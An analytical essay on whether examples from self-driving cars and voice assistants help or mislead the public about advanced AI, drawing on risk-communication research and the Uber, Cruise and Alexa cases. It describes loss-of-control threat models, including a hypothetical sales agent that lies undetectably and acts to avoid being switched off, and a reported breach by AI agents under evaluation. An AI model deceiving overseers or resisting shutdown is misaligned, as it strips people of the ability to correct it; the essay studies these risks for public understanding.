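# Do Examples from Everyday Technology Help or Mislead the Public about Advanced AI?

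## The question and how an answer would be measured

People who explain the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to the public often start with products their audience already knows, such as self-driving cars and voice assistants, then move on to far more capable systems. Whether this works is a question for risk communication, the study of how people learn about hazards and respond to them. Familiar products may make a distant danger easier to believe in, but they may also lead people to think that the danger is a faulty product.

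One such text is the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It begins, "From SIRI to self-driving cars, artificial intelligence (AI) is progressing rapidly." (Siri is Apple's voice assistant.) It calls the AI of its day "narrow", meaning that each system performs one kind of task, and contrasts it with a general AI that would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. A few paragraphs later it discusses superintelligence and says some experts worry that creating it might be the last event in human history.

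The explainer's step from product to advanced AI is clearest in a short parable. A passenger who asks an "obedient intelligent car" to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The next sentence replaces the car with a superintelligent system in charge of a geoengineering project, which wrecks the ecosystem as a side effect and treats human attempts to stop it as a threat. This system is far more capable than the car, and it also resists correction. The car example illustrates an instruction taken too literally, but not this resistance.

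The explainer also uses cars elsewhere to make other points. One passage lists the car with the aeroplane, the pacemaker and the power grid as things an AI system must run properly. Another uses a driverless car hitting someone to make the point that the victim has no reason to care whether the car is conscious. A reader who remembered only those passages could reasonably conclude that the worry is about cars crashing.

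The text is at least as old as September 2017, when the website SwissCognitive reposted its opening with credit to the Future of Life Institute (2017). Its claim that today's AI is all narrow no longer holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes general-purpose systems that pass medical exams and help to write software. But texts about advanced AI still start with everyday technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a later page, opens with recommender algorithms, chatbots and self-driving cars and reaches human extinction within a few paragraphs. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for beginners, ranks Siri, Alexa and self-driving software lowest on a scale with superintelligence at the top. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "accidents with self-driving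 vehicles" among the problems AI already causes, and in the next sentence turns to scientists who wondered what would happen if AI became uncontrollable. These texts show how campaigners and teachers write, but only a study of readers can show what readers take from them.

### The basic terms

A *device example* is a familiar product, such as a self-driving car or voice assistant, that someone uses to explain AI or its risks. *Advanced AI* means systems that match or exceed people in most intellectual work and can act on their own, including systems more capable than today's.

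A *reliability failure* is harm that occurs because a system cannot do its task well enough. Examples include a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a chatbot that invents a precedent for a legal brief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability more broadly, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. By that standard, the ride to the airport would also count as a failure, since no passenger intended it. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a system that lacks the skill for its task from a skilled system with the wrong goal.

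*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a capable AI system that acts against their interests. According to the same review, a system would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The review treats loss of control separately from reliability problems, and in February 2026 it judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of it.

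*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, discusses an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together outside a laboratory. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

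Everyday English makes the two kinds of harm easy to confuse. We say a driver who skids on ice has "lost control" of the car, though the car has no aims and is not resisting the driver.

### Two rival claims

Supporters of device examples can appeal to *spillover*, in which concern about one AI example extends to other AI systems or risks. Someone who has seen a car drive itself with no person at the wheel may find it easier to take seriously a machine that acts against people's wishes. The rival claim, *redirection*, is that the example changes which AI problem people think about, whether or not it changes their overall concern. For example, a reader who began with a warning about superintelligence would end up thinking about a car's sensors and brakes.

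The two claims imply conflicting advice for a campaigner, but both can be true of the same audience. Examples may also redirect attention to something other than product faults. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on a national poll, quote a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. The trucks he imagines work perfectly, and his chief worry is his job. This is one man's remark, and there is no way to tell whether picturing the trucks caused his worry or resulted from it.

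A device example can also lower concern. A 2023 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, cited the huge investments in self-driving vehicles that had yet to pay off as a reason to doubt that impressive performance on some tasks means humanlike intelligence is coming. The campaign texts, by contrast, use self-driving cars to introduce talk of superintelligence.

To find out what an example does, researchers need a *framing experiment*, which randomly assigns people to different descriptions of an issue and compares their later answers. An ordinary survey can't show whether the example changed people's answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analysed answers from 5,255 US adults and found that the groups more worried about AI also rated local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk or distracted drivers, as more serious.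 Thinking about AI is very unlikely to have made the roads seem more dangerous. The more likely explanation, which the researchers favour, is that some people have a general outlook that makes many hazards seem threatening. The same outlook could explain why a survey found worry about self-driving cars and worry about advanced AI in the same people. Random assignment removes this explanation because people of every outlook land in each group in roughly equal numbers.

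The choice of comparison group also matters. If one group reads about a self-driving car and the other reads nothing, the experiment tests whether the example works better than no explanation. A campaigner usually wants to know whether it works better than a plain description of advanced AI that doesn't mention the car.

### Four outcomes

"Did the example help?" can refer to four different results, and a study that measures one of them leaves the others open.

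*Level of concern* is how worried people are about a stated risk. It is easy to ask about, but the answers are easy to misread. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, cites a British survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. The 28% figure alone could suggest low pessimism, even though it is twice the share who saw more benefits. The review also notes that AI "is not just one thing" and that survey questions range from single products to AI in general. This is a problem for studies of device examples, because a person who has just read about a car crash and then rates her concern about "AI" may be rating the car.

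Another measure is *which problem people name*. The cleanest method is to ask what worries them most about AI and let them answer in their own words, before any other question can suggest an answer. A list of options that includes loss of control will prompt people to think of it who would not have raised it themselves.

*Accuracy of understanding* is harder to measure. Surveys often ask people to rate their own knowledge, as Dreksler and colleagues report, and only some surveys test it. A useful test would include questions whose answers don't depend on how likely one thinks disaster is. For example, it could include whether an AI system has to malfunction, or has to become conscious, before it acts against people's interests in the scenarios that worry researchers.

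The last outcome is *which policies people support*. Different problems call for different remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses legal liability and better information about system performance for reliability failures, and rules on AI systems' access and permissions for loss of control. But many popular proposals would appeal to someone worried about either. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Neither figure shows what people worry about most. A computer scientist at the university, commenting on the results, said that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

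An invented example shows how the first two outcomes can move together. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to two equal groups. One group reads a short text about a self-driving car that crashes, followed by a warning about advanced AI, and the other reads only the warning. Concern about advanced AI is 40% without the car and 44% with it. The share naming product faults as the main AI problem is 20% without the car and 45% with it. A researcher who asked only about concern would correctly report a modest success, while one who asked only about the main problem would correctly report that the car made people more likely to name product faults.

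The source of the extra 25 points also matters. If each person names only one problem, the share naming product faults can rise only if the share giving some other answer falls. The table shows two ways this could happen, using invented figures throughout.

| Invented figures | Warning alone | With car, version A | With car, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about advanced AI | 40% | 44% | 44% |
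| Main problem: product faults | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| Main problem: loss of control | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Main problem: jobs, fraud or another harm | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| No problem named | 30% | 5% | 30% |

In version A, people who would otherwise have had no answer give the car as theirs, and the share answering loss of control stays at a quarter. In version B, most of the car's gain comes from people who would otherwise have answered loss of control. Readers could not tell the two versions apart if a study published only the first two rows, yet a campaigner would want to respond to them very differently.

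An experiment of ordinary size could detect a large redirection but miss a small spillover, even if both were real. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference in concern is about 4.3 percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 44% could be due to chance. The jump from 20% to 45% would show up with a few hundred participants.

### What would count as misleading

People can name a different problem without being mistaken. Self-driving cars do have accidents, and someone who puts accidents first may understand loss of control but think it unlikely. A stricter test is whether people who saw the device example are more likely than the comparison group to hold a false belief about advanced AI, such as that only a defective system could be dangerous or that a system that performs its tasks well must be safe.

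Many people who call an example "misleading" mean, more loosely, that it draws attention to the wrong problem. That criticism depends on which problem is the right one, and experts have not agreed on that. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the most popular area, weapons and cyberattacks, so there is no agreed expert ranking against which to mark the public's answers.

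Experts are more deeply divided about loss of control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a "controllable tool" or as an "uncontrollable agent". Experts who hold the first view could take the invented rise from 20% to 45% as a sign that the public now understands the problems AI really causes, while those who hold the second could conclude that a quarter of the audience now worries about ordinary product faults instead of loss of control.

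Some scholars would consider a device example a correction if it drew people's attention back to existing products. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 and concluded that the dominant stories about AI, including those about superintelligence, "distract and mislead" the public. The interviews record what scholars believed about those stories and did not test the public's understanding. They also predate today's general-purpose systems.

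The stricter test avoids most of this dispute. Someone who comes away believing that only faulty AI can be dangerous has misunderstood the argument about loss of control, whether or not that argument is correct.

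## Why a familiar example might raise concern or narrow it

Psychologists have proposed several ways a familiar example could change how people judge an unfamiliar risk. Most of the experiments behind these proposals were about other topics, such as word lists or climate change, so applying them to AI is an inference. This section applies each proposal to the same hypothetical text, which describes a self-driving car crash and then warns about advanced AI.

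### Availability

The availability heuristic is the best-known reason to expect the crash to raise concern. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, defined it as judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people seem to have mistaken that ease for frequency.

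The end of the paper discusses unique events, whose likelihood nobody can work out by counting cases, and it relies on everyday observations instead of experiments. For example, people who see an overturned car by the road feel for a while that an accident is more likely. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge an event that seems to have no precedent by trying to imagine how the present could lead to it. If no reasonable path comes to mind, they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely. This is probably the best argument for device examples, because an example gives at least one story to a reader who could not imagine how software might hurt anyone.

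However, that story is about a crash. The paper also describes a clinician who can recall only one patient comparable to the one she is assessing. Her judgement may then depend mainly on how similar the two patients are. By the same reasoning, a crash would make loss of control seem more likely only to readers who think a crash and loss of control are alike.

Availability could also narrow what people worry about. Tversky and Kahneman argued that one compelling scenario can stop people from thinking of others, especially those with different outcomes. They cited research on flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth their concern. If the crash has the same effect, readers will expect AI to cause harm on the scale of a road accident. They may come to think such harm is more likely but still not consider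 anything worse.

### Self-reference

People also remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977) showed 32 students 40 adjectives and asked whether each was in big letters, rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word, or described the student. They asked each question about ten different adjectives. In a surprise memory test afterwards, students recalled an average of 2.84 of the ten adjectives they had compared with themselves, 1.33 of those they had judged for meaning and 0.34 of those they had judged for size.

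Campaigners have drawn on this research. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the public finds an AI takeover hard to engage with partly because nobody has experienced anything like it, and partly because people avoid thoughts of death and have poor intuition for exponential growth. They recommend describing concrete harms that people can connect with their own lives. But Rogers and colleagues measured memory for adjectives, and better memory need not mean more worry. Their result supports the narrower prediction that readers will remember whichever part of a message they relate to themselves, which is the car in a question such as "Would you let this car take your children to school?"

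The choice of device also matters, because someone who has never ridden in a self-driving car may relate more easily to the voice assistant in her kitchen.

### Psychological distance

Another argument for device examples is that people neglect dangers that seem far away. Construal level theory, from social psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space, likelihood or social relation. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A guest thinks about love and celebration a year ahead, and about what to wear and how to get there the day before. A self-driving car is closer than advanced AI in most of these ways, since it already exists and drives on real streets among ordinary people.

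Calderon and colleagues found little support for the theory's central claim in four experiments on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. An influential early experiment had found that distance in time made people's thinking more abstract by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect, but the new figure was 0.08. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a critical commentary, attributes the small effects to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations, and reports a new study that does find an effect of time. The dispute is still open, but people who skim a campaign leaflet are often inattentive too, so an effect that appears only when people pay attention may be of little use to a campaigner.

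Campaigners are more interested in whether closeness changes what people believe and do, which researchers have tested many times for climate change. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 40 correlational and 34 experimental studies. In the correlational studies, people who felt that climate change was distant tended to do less about it (r = −0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). In the experiments, attempts to make it feel closer had almost no effect on action (r = 0.03). A likely reason for the difference is that people who already care about climate change also see it as close, and act because they care.

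Another possible reason is that the experiments did not change how close people felt. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024) note in *'Going the distance'?* that such attempts often fail to reduce perceived distance by much. There may also have been little distance to reduce. van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby. If people think of advanced AI as further off, a device example has more distance to reduce than a climate message does.

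Even a successful message may change belief without changing behaviour. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The intervention that made climate change feel closer increased belief in it the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. That intervention also appeared to reduce the number of trees that participants earned for a planting charity by doing a tedious online task. The interventions that seemed to reduce tree planting were also the longest, so participants may have run out of time.

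Nobel and Hiscox (2025) had more success in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, a randomised experiment in which a bank emailed 12,985 Australian customers in wildfire-prone areas about protecting their homes. Naming the customer's suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48% to 0.96%. The numbers are small (31 people against 62), but the experiment measured real behaviour. The email made people feel closer to a fire and gave them advice about fire, so the nearest equivalent would be a message about self-driving cars in the reader's suburb, with advice on crossing the road. A text that uses a car to warn about advanced AI instead makes people feel closer to one hazard in order to raise concern about another.

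According to *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, construal level theory predicts that closeness changes what people base their decisions on, and it may not predict that closeness increases concern. In two experiments, people who thought of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism, and people who thought of it as close relied more on fear. The result for fear held only when the researchers measured fear through participants' own reports, not when they tried to induce it.

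### Typical examples and comparisons

A familiar example might narrow concern because of how people represent categories. According to prototype theory, as explained in the textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation*, people keep one summary of a category's features and give the most weight to the most frequent ones. In the summary for birds, wings and feathers carry a lot of weight, eating worms less, and living in Antarctica less still. Someone whose summary of AI comes from cars and voice assistants might give a lot of weight to "does one job" and "sometimes gets it wrong", and almost none to "resists correction". She would then expect advanced AI to be a product that sometimes gets things wrong.

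An additional example should most influence people whose idea of AI is vague, and there may be many of them. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports, citing earlier research, that many people struggle to tell machine learning, robotics and automation apart.

An example can also push judgement in the opposite direction. In a model by Bless and Schwarz (2010), people's judgement moves towards an example that comes to mind if they count it as part of what they are judging, but away from it if they use it as the standard of comparison. People are more likely to count an example as part of what they are judging if it seems representative, and the norms of conversation also affect whether they think it relevant.

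The Future of Life Institute's older explainer first encourages readers to count Siri and self-driving cars as AI, then contrasts them with general AI, which makes them the standard for judging it. A system that could outthink people may seem more alarming when compared with a voice assistant that sets timers than it would alone. It may seem less alarming when compared with a fatal self-driving car crash, because it has not yet hurt anyone.

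### Exemplification

Journalists often illustrate a problem with a single case, such as one family's eviction in a report on housing. In *Effects of popular exemplars in television news*, Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave describe these cases, or exemplars, as reports that represent the typical features of a group of events. According to exemplification theory, developed by the communication scholar Dolf Zillmann, audiences rely on such cases to judge how common or serious the wider problem is, even when the report also gives statistics. In experiments, messages with exemplars are generally more persuasive than those without, although critics say that many of the theory's other predictions lack support.

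An evicted family is an example of the housing problem, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is an example of a reliability failure, not of loss of control. The theory therefore predicts that readers will come to see faulty products as a common and serious AI problem. It gives no clear reason to expect them to worry more about loss of control, unless they treat both as one problem called "AI".

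### Familiarity and dread

A familiar example might also make advanced AI seem less frightening. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards and found that the ratings varied mainly along two dimensions. These were "dread", which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and "unknown risk", which was high for those that seemed new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The public's sense of risk followed dread more closely than unknown risk.

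Slovic also pointed out that a train crash can kill many people but cause little public alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

The predicted effect of a device example therefore depends on the device. Comparing advanced AI with a kitchen speaker could make it seem familiar and harmless. A self-driving car is a less obvious case, because its passengers aren't in control and many people have never been in one. To those people, a crash might seem more like the reactor accident than the train crash. As self-driving cars become ordinary, the example should become less useful to the campaigner.

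### Two senses of anchoring

Critics may say that device examples "anchor" people to today's products. Anchoring has a narrower meaning in psychology, which *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes as adjustment from a starting value, usually in numerical predictions. To test for it in this debate, a researcher could ask one group whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 1%, ask another group the same question with 50%, and then ask everyone for their own estimate. If anchoring occurred, the second group's estimates would be higher.

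The first numbers people see can affect their estimates. In an experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's earlier paper, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw it written from 1 up to 8 gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that students extrapolated from the first few multiplications, which give a larger number when the sequence starts with 8.

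A story about a self-driving car usually includes no starting number. People debating device examples use "anchoring" loosely to mean tying a subject to an example, and experiments with starting numbers are not evidence for that kind of anchoring. Availability and typicality describe the supposed effect better.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table applies each mechanism to the text about the crash, compared with the same warning about advanced AI on its own.

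| Mechanism | Concern about advanced AI | Problem people name |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: an example comes easily to mind | Higher, if the crash seems similar to what advanced AI might do | Crashes and other product faults |
| Availability: one scenario blocks others | Lower, or limited to harm on the scale of a crash | Product faults instead of loss of control |
| Self-reference | No direct prediction | Whichever part readers relate to themselves, probably the car |
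| Psychological distance | Slightly higher at most, judging by climate experiments | No clear prediction |
| Typicality: readers count the car as typical AI | Closer to their concern about cars | Product faults |
| Contrast: readers use the car as a standard | Further from their concern about cars | Whatever the text says is different about advanced AI |
| Exemplification | Higher only if readers see all AI harms as one problem | Product faults |
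| Familiarity | Lower, unless the car itself seems strange or uncontrollable | No clear prediction |
| Anchoring, strict sense | None without a number | None |

The mechanisms' predictions conflict mainly on how concerned people will be. An easily remembered crash could raise concern, while familiarity, or a scenario that keeps people from thinking of worse ones, could lower it. If these effects are similar in size, they would cancel out, and an experiment that measured only concern would find no effect. The predictions conflict less on which problem people will name, because most of the mechanisms that make a prediction suggest people will name product faults.

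Contrast is the exception, and it conflicts with typicality in both columns. A framing experiment could test the two against each other by telling one group that the car is an early form of advanced AI and another that advanced AI would be nothing like the car.

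## What failures of cars and voice assistants share with the risks of advanced AI

An example from an everyday device can persuade people and still be a poor analogy for advanced AI. Case reports record what a machine did, why, and how its makers responded. They can show how closely a product failure resembles loss of control over AI, but not what audiences conclude from hearing about it.

This section compares loss of control over advanced AI with three well-known cases: a fatal crash in Arizona, a collision in San Francisco and a dangerous suggestion from a voice assistant. The comparison below covers what caused the failure, what greater competence would have changed, how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the system resisted correction.

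### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

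The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which would have allowed it to predict her path from her movement. Uber had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

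The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. By then it was too late, so the car began to slow gently and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. It was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. Volvo's simulations suggest that the car's original emergency braking and collision warning might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched them off during self-driving tests to avoid possible radar interference.

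The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely looked at the video of the remaining operator.

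Much of this was a reliability failure in the narrow sense, because the software could not recognise a person with a bicycle. The software did follow its braking rule correctly, but the rule was bad because it prevented hard braking that could have made the impact less severe. Uber later dropped the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable.

The car did not resist correction. The self-driving system disengaged, as Uber had designed it to, when the operator turned the steering wheel. She did so 0.02 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid the crash.

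### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the regulator, explains the second movement. After a collision, the software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It misclassified this one as a side impact and pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger after a crash. All 950 copies of the driverless software had the same fault. Cruise wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still.

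The car's mistake lasted seconds, but Cruise took a month to describe it in its written reports. Federal rules required the company to report what happened before, during and after the crash. The *Consent Order*, Cruise's 2024 settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says the company left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November. On 3 October, Cruise had given the agency a video that showed the dragging. The company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

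Cruise (2024) released an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and General Motors had hired. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play the video in those briefings and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and the presenters did not mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers also found Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting media reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

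The lawyers concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by showing the video, but they interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and none of the regulators. Cruise later accepted a criminal charge over its written report. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the company admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Prosecutors deferred the case in exchange for Cruise's agreement to pay a $500,000 fine and meet conditions for three years.

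Some researchers worry that a capable AI system could deceive the people overseeing it. The San Francisco case differs because the people who ran the system, rather than the system itself, left the dragging out of their reports, although the video showed it.

### Alexa's "challenge"

The evidence for the third case is thinner, consisting of press reports, a screenshot and Amazon's statements. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. According to a screenshot her mother posted, which the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported on, Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a coin to the exposed prongs.

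SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) reports that the answer came from an online article warning against such challenges. The software appears to have matched the word "challenge" without detecting that the article was meant to stop people from trying it. Amazon called the answer an error and told the BBC that it had acted swiftly to fix it, according to Mixmag's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket*.

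Alexa could only make the suggestion, so no one would have been hurt unless a person picked up the coin and acted on it.

### The five points compared

The last column describes loss of control as researchers who worry about it present it.

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Alexa, 2021 | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Misclassified pedestrian, bad braking rule, inattentive operator | Misread collision, followed by a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger | Apparently missed the purpose of a warning | A capable system acts against people's interests |
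| Effect of greater competence | Less danger | Less danger | Less danger | Possibly more danger |
| Scale | One death | One person dragged, with the same fault in 950 copies | One known household | Potentially all of society |
| Reversibility | The death was permanent, but Uber could change the software | Cruise could stop its cars and update them | Amazon could change the answer | People may be unable to undo it |
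| Resists correction | No | No | No | Yes |

One person was hurt in the Cruise case, but every copy of the software had the same fault, and a widely used AI model could also have one fault in every copy. A company can put the same mistake into hundreds of cars with one release, while a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver. The company can also correct all the cars with one update, provided it still controls them.

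An accident can cause irreversible harm and still leave people able to correct what caused it. The woman's death in the Tempe crash was irreversible, but Uber could stop testing, study the data and change the software. Losing control of advanced AI would take away that opportunity to learn from a failure and try again.

### Why greater competence matters most

The main mismatch is in the second row of the table. A driving system that is better at recognising people and predicting their movements should hit fewer of them, and the newest safety data from driverless taxis fit that expectation.

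Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The reduction was 82% for crashes with any injury and, according to a post about these figures (Waymo, 2026), 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians.

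These are Waymo's own figures about its cars, although they are based on crash reports that federal rules require. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it acknowledges that no comparison between human and driverless crashes is perfect.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road-safety research group, reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). After removing duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a human driver would probably never report to the police, its researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and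 it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies did not publish their mileage.

Both analyses compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Neither follows one driving system as it improves, so they support the point about competence only indirectly. Still, it is hard to see why better recognition of pedestrians would have made the Tempe crash more likely.

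In arguments about loss of control, by contrast, greater skill makes an AI more dangerous even if its goal stays the same. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to increase sales, and the agent finds that lying to customers works. If the agent is clumsy, its lies are easy to spot and the company switches it off. A more skilled agent tells lies that nobody notices. A still more skilled one might work out that being switched off would reduce its sales, and take steps to prevent it.

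One objection is that a more competent agent should also be better at understanding what its owners want, so it might realise that they never wanted it to lie. Researchers who worry about loss of control answer that a system can understand what people want without acting on it, much as a fraudster understands what his victims want. The disagreement is therefore about whether the training that makes systems more capable also gives them better goals. The number of car crashes can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the cars lacked skill or pursued the wrong goal.

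A reader introduced to advanced AI through the Tempe crash could reasonably conclude that AI is dangerous because it is not yet good enough. Waymo's record would then suggest that the problem is going away on its own. That reader would believe that a system that performs its tasks well must be safe, which is one of the false beliefs in the stricter test of misleading examples.

### What the cases do share with advanced AI

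Defenders of device examples can reply that these failures also involved people and companies, and that advanced AI will involve them too. The best-supported similarity is that people watch a machine less carefully once they trust it. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor an automated system too little, often because it rarely fails. It cited evidence of the same problem in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The IIHS also warns that many drivers put too much trust in partly automated cars, which still need a person to watch the road.

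Complacency can make a better system more dangerous. Suppose a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its alert supervisor catches 99% of them. One mistake gets past the supervisor every 100,000 miles. An improved car makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its supervisor has become bored and catches only 80%. One mistake now gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

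Of the car cases, the supervisor's boredom comes closest to illustrating the claim that danger can grow with competence, and it applies directly to people who supervise AI agents. But the danger still comes from the car's mistakes, so the boredom would no longer matter if engineers could remove them all. In the sales example, removing mistakes would not help, because the skilled agent makes none by its own standard.

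In these cases, designers also wrote rules that worked badly in situations they had not planned for. Uber meant its braking rule to prevent unnecessary emergency manoeuvres, and Cruise meant its pullover rule to make the aftermath of a collision safer. Designers of advanced AI similarly struggle to put what they want into a form that a machine will follow in every situation. The car rules were much simpler, though, and engineers could rewrite them once they had found the faults. Nobody can yet rewrite the goals of a large AI model in the same way, because its developers train it on examples and feedback instead of writing its goals line by line.

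Poor disclosure carries over more directly to advanced AI. Regulators depended on Cruise for an account of what its car had done, and the company left out the most serious part. An AI company could do the same after an incident with a model, and outsiders might find the omission harder to discover if the incident happened out of public view, with no witnesses or injured person. Campaigners for mandatory incident reports may find the Cruise case a better example than the Tempe crash, even though the rules for vehicles and AI models differ.

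The evidence for commercial pressure is weaker. The NTSB traced Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture, and it gives mainly technical reasons for the decisions to switch off Volvo's braking and remove the second operator. It does not conclude that competition caused the crash. The investigation report that Cruise released documents leaders' preoccupation with news coverage, which is a kind of commercial pressure, but it concerns what the company said after the collision. Neither case is enough to show that companies rush development at the expense of safety.

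### From devices to agents

Several of the mismatches arise because campaigners choose narrow devices as examples, but by late 2026 they can use more general products instead. In December 2026, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Meta also markets a personal agent, called Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

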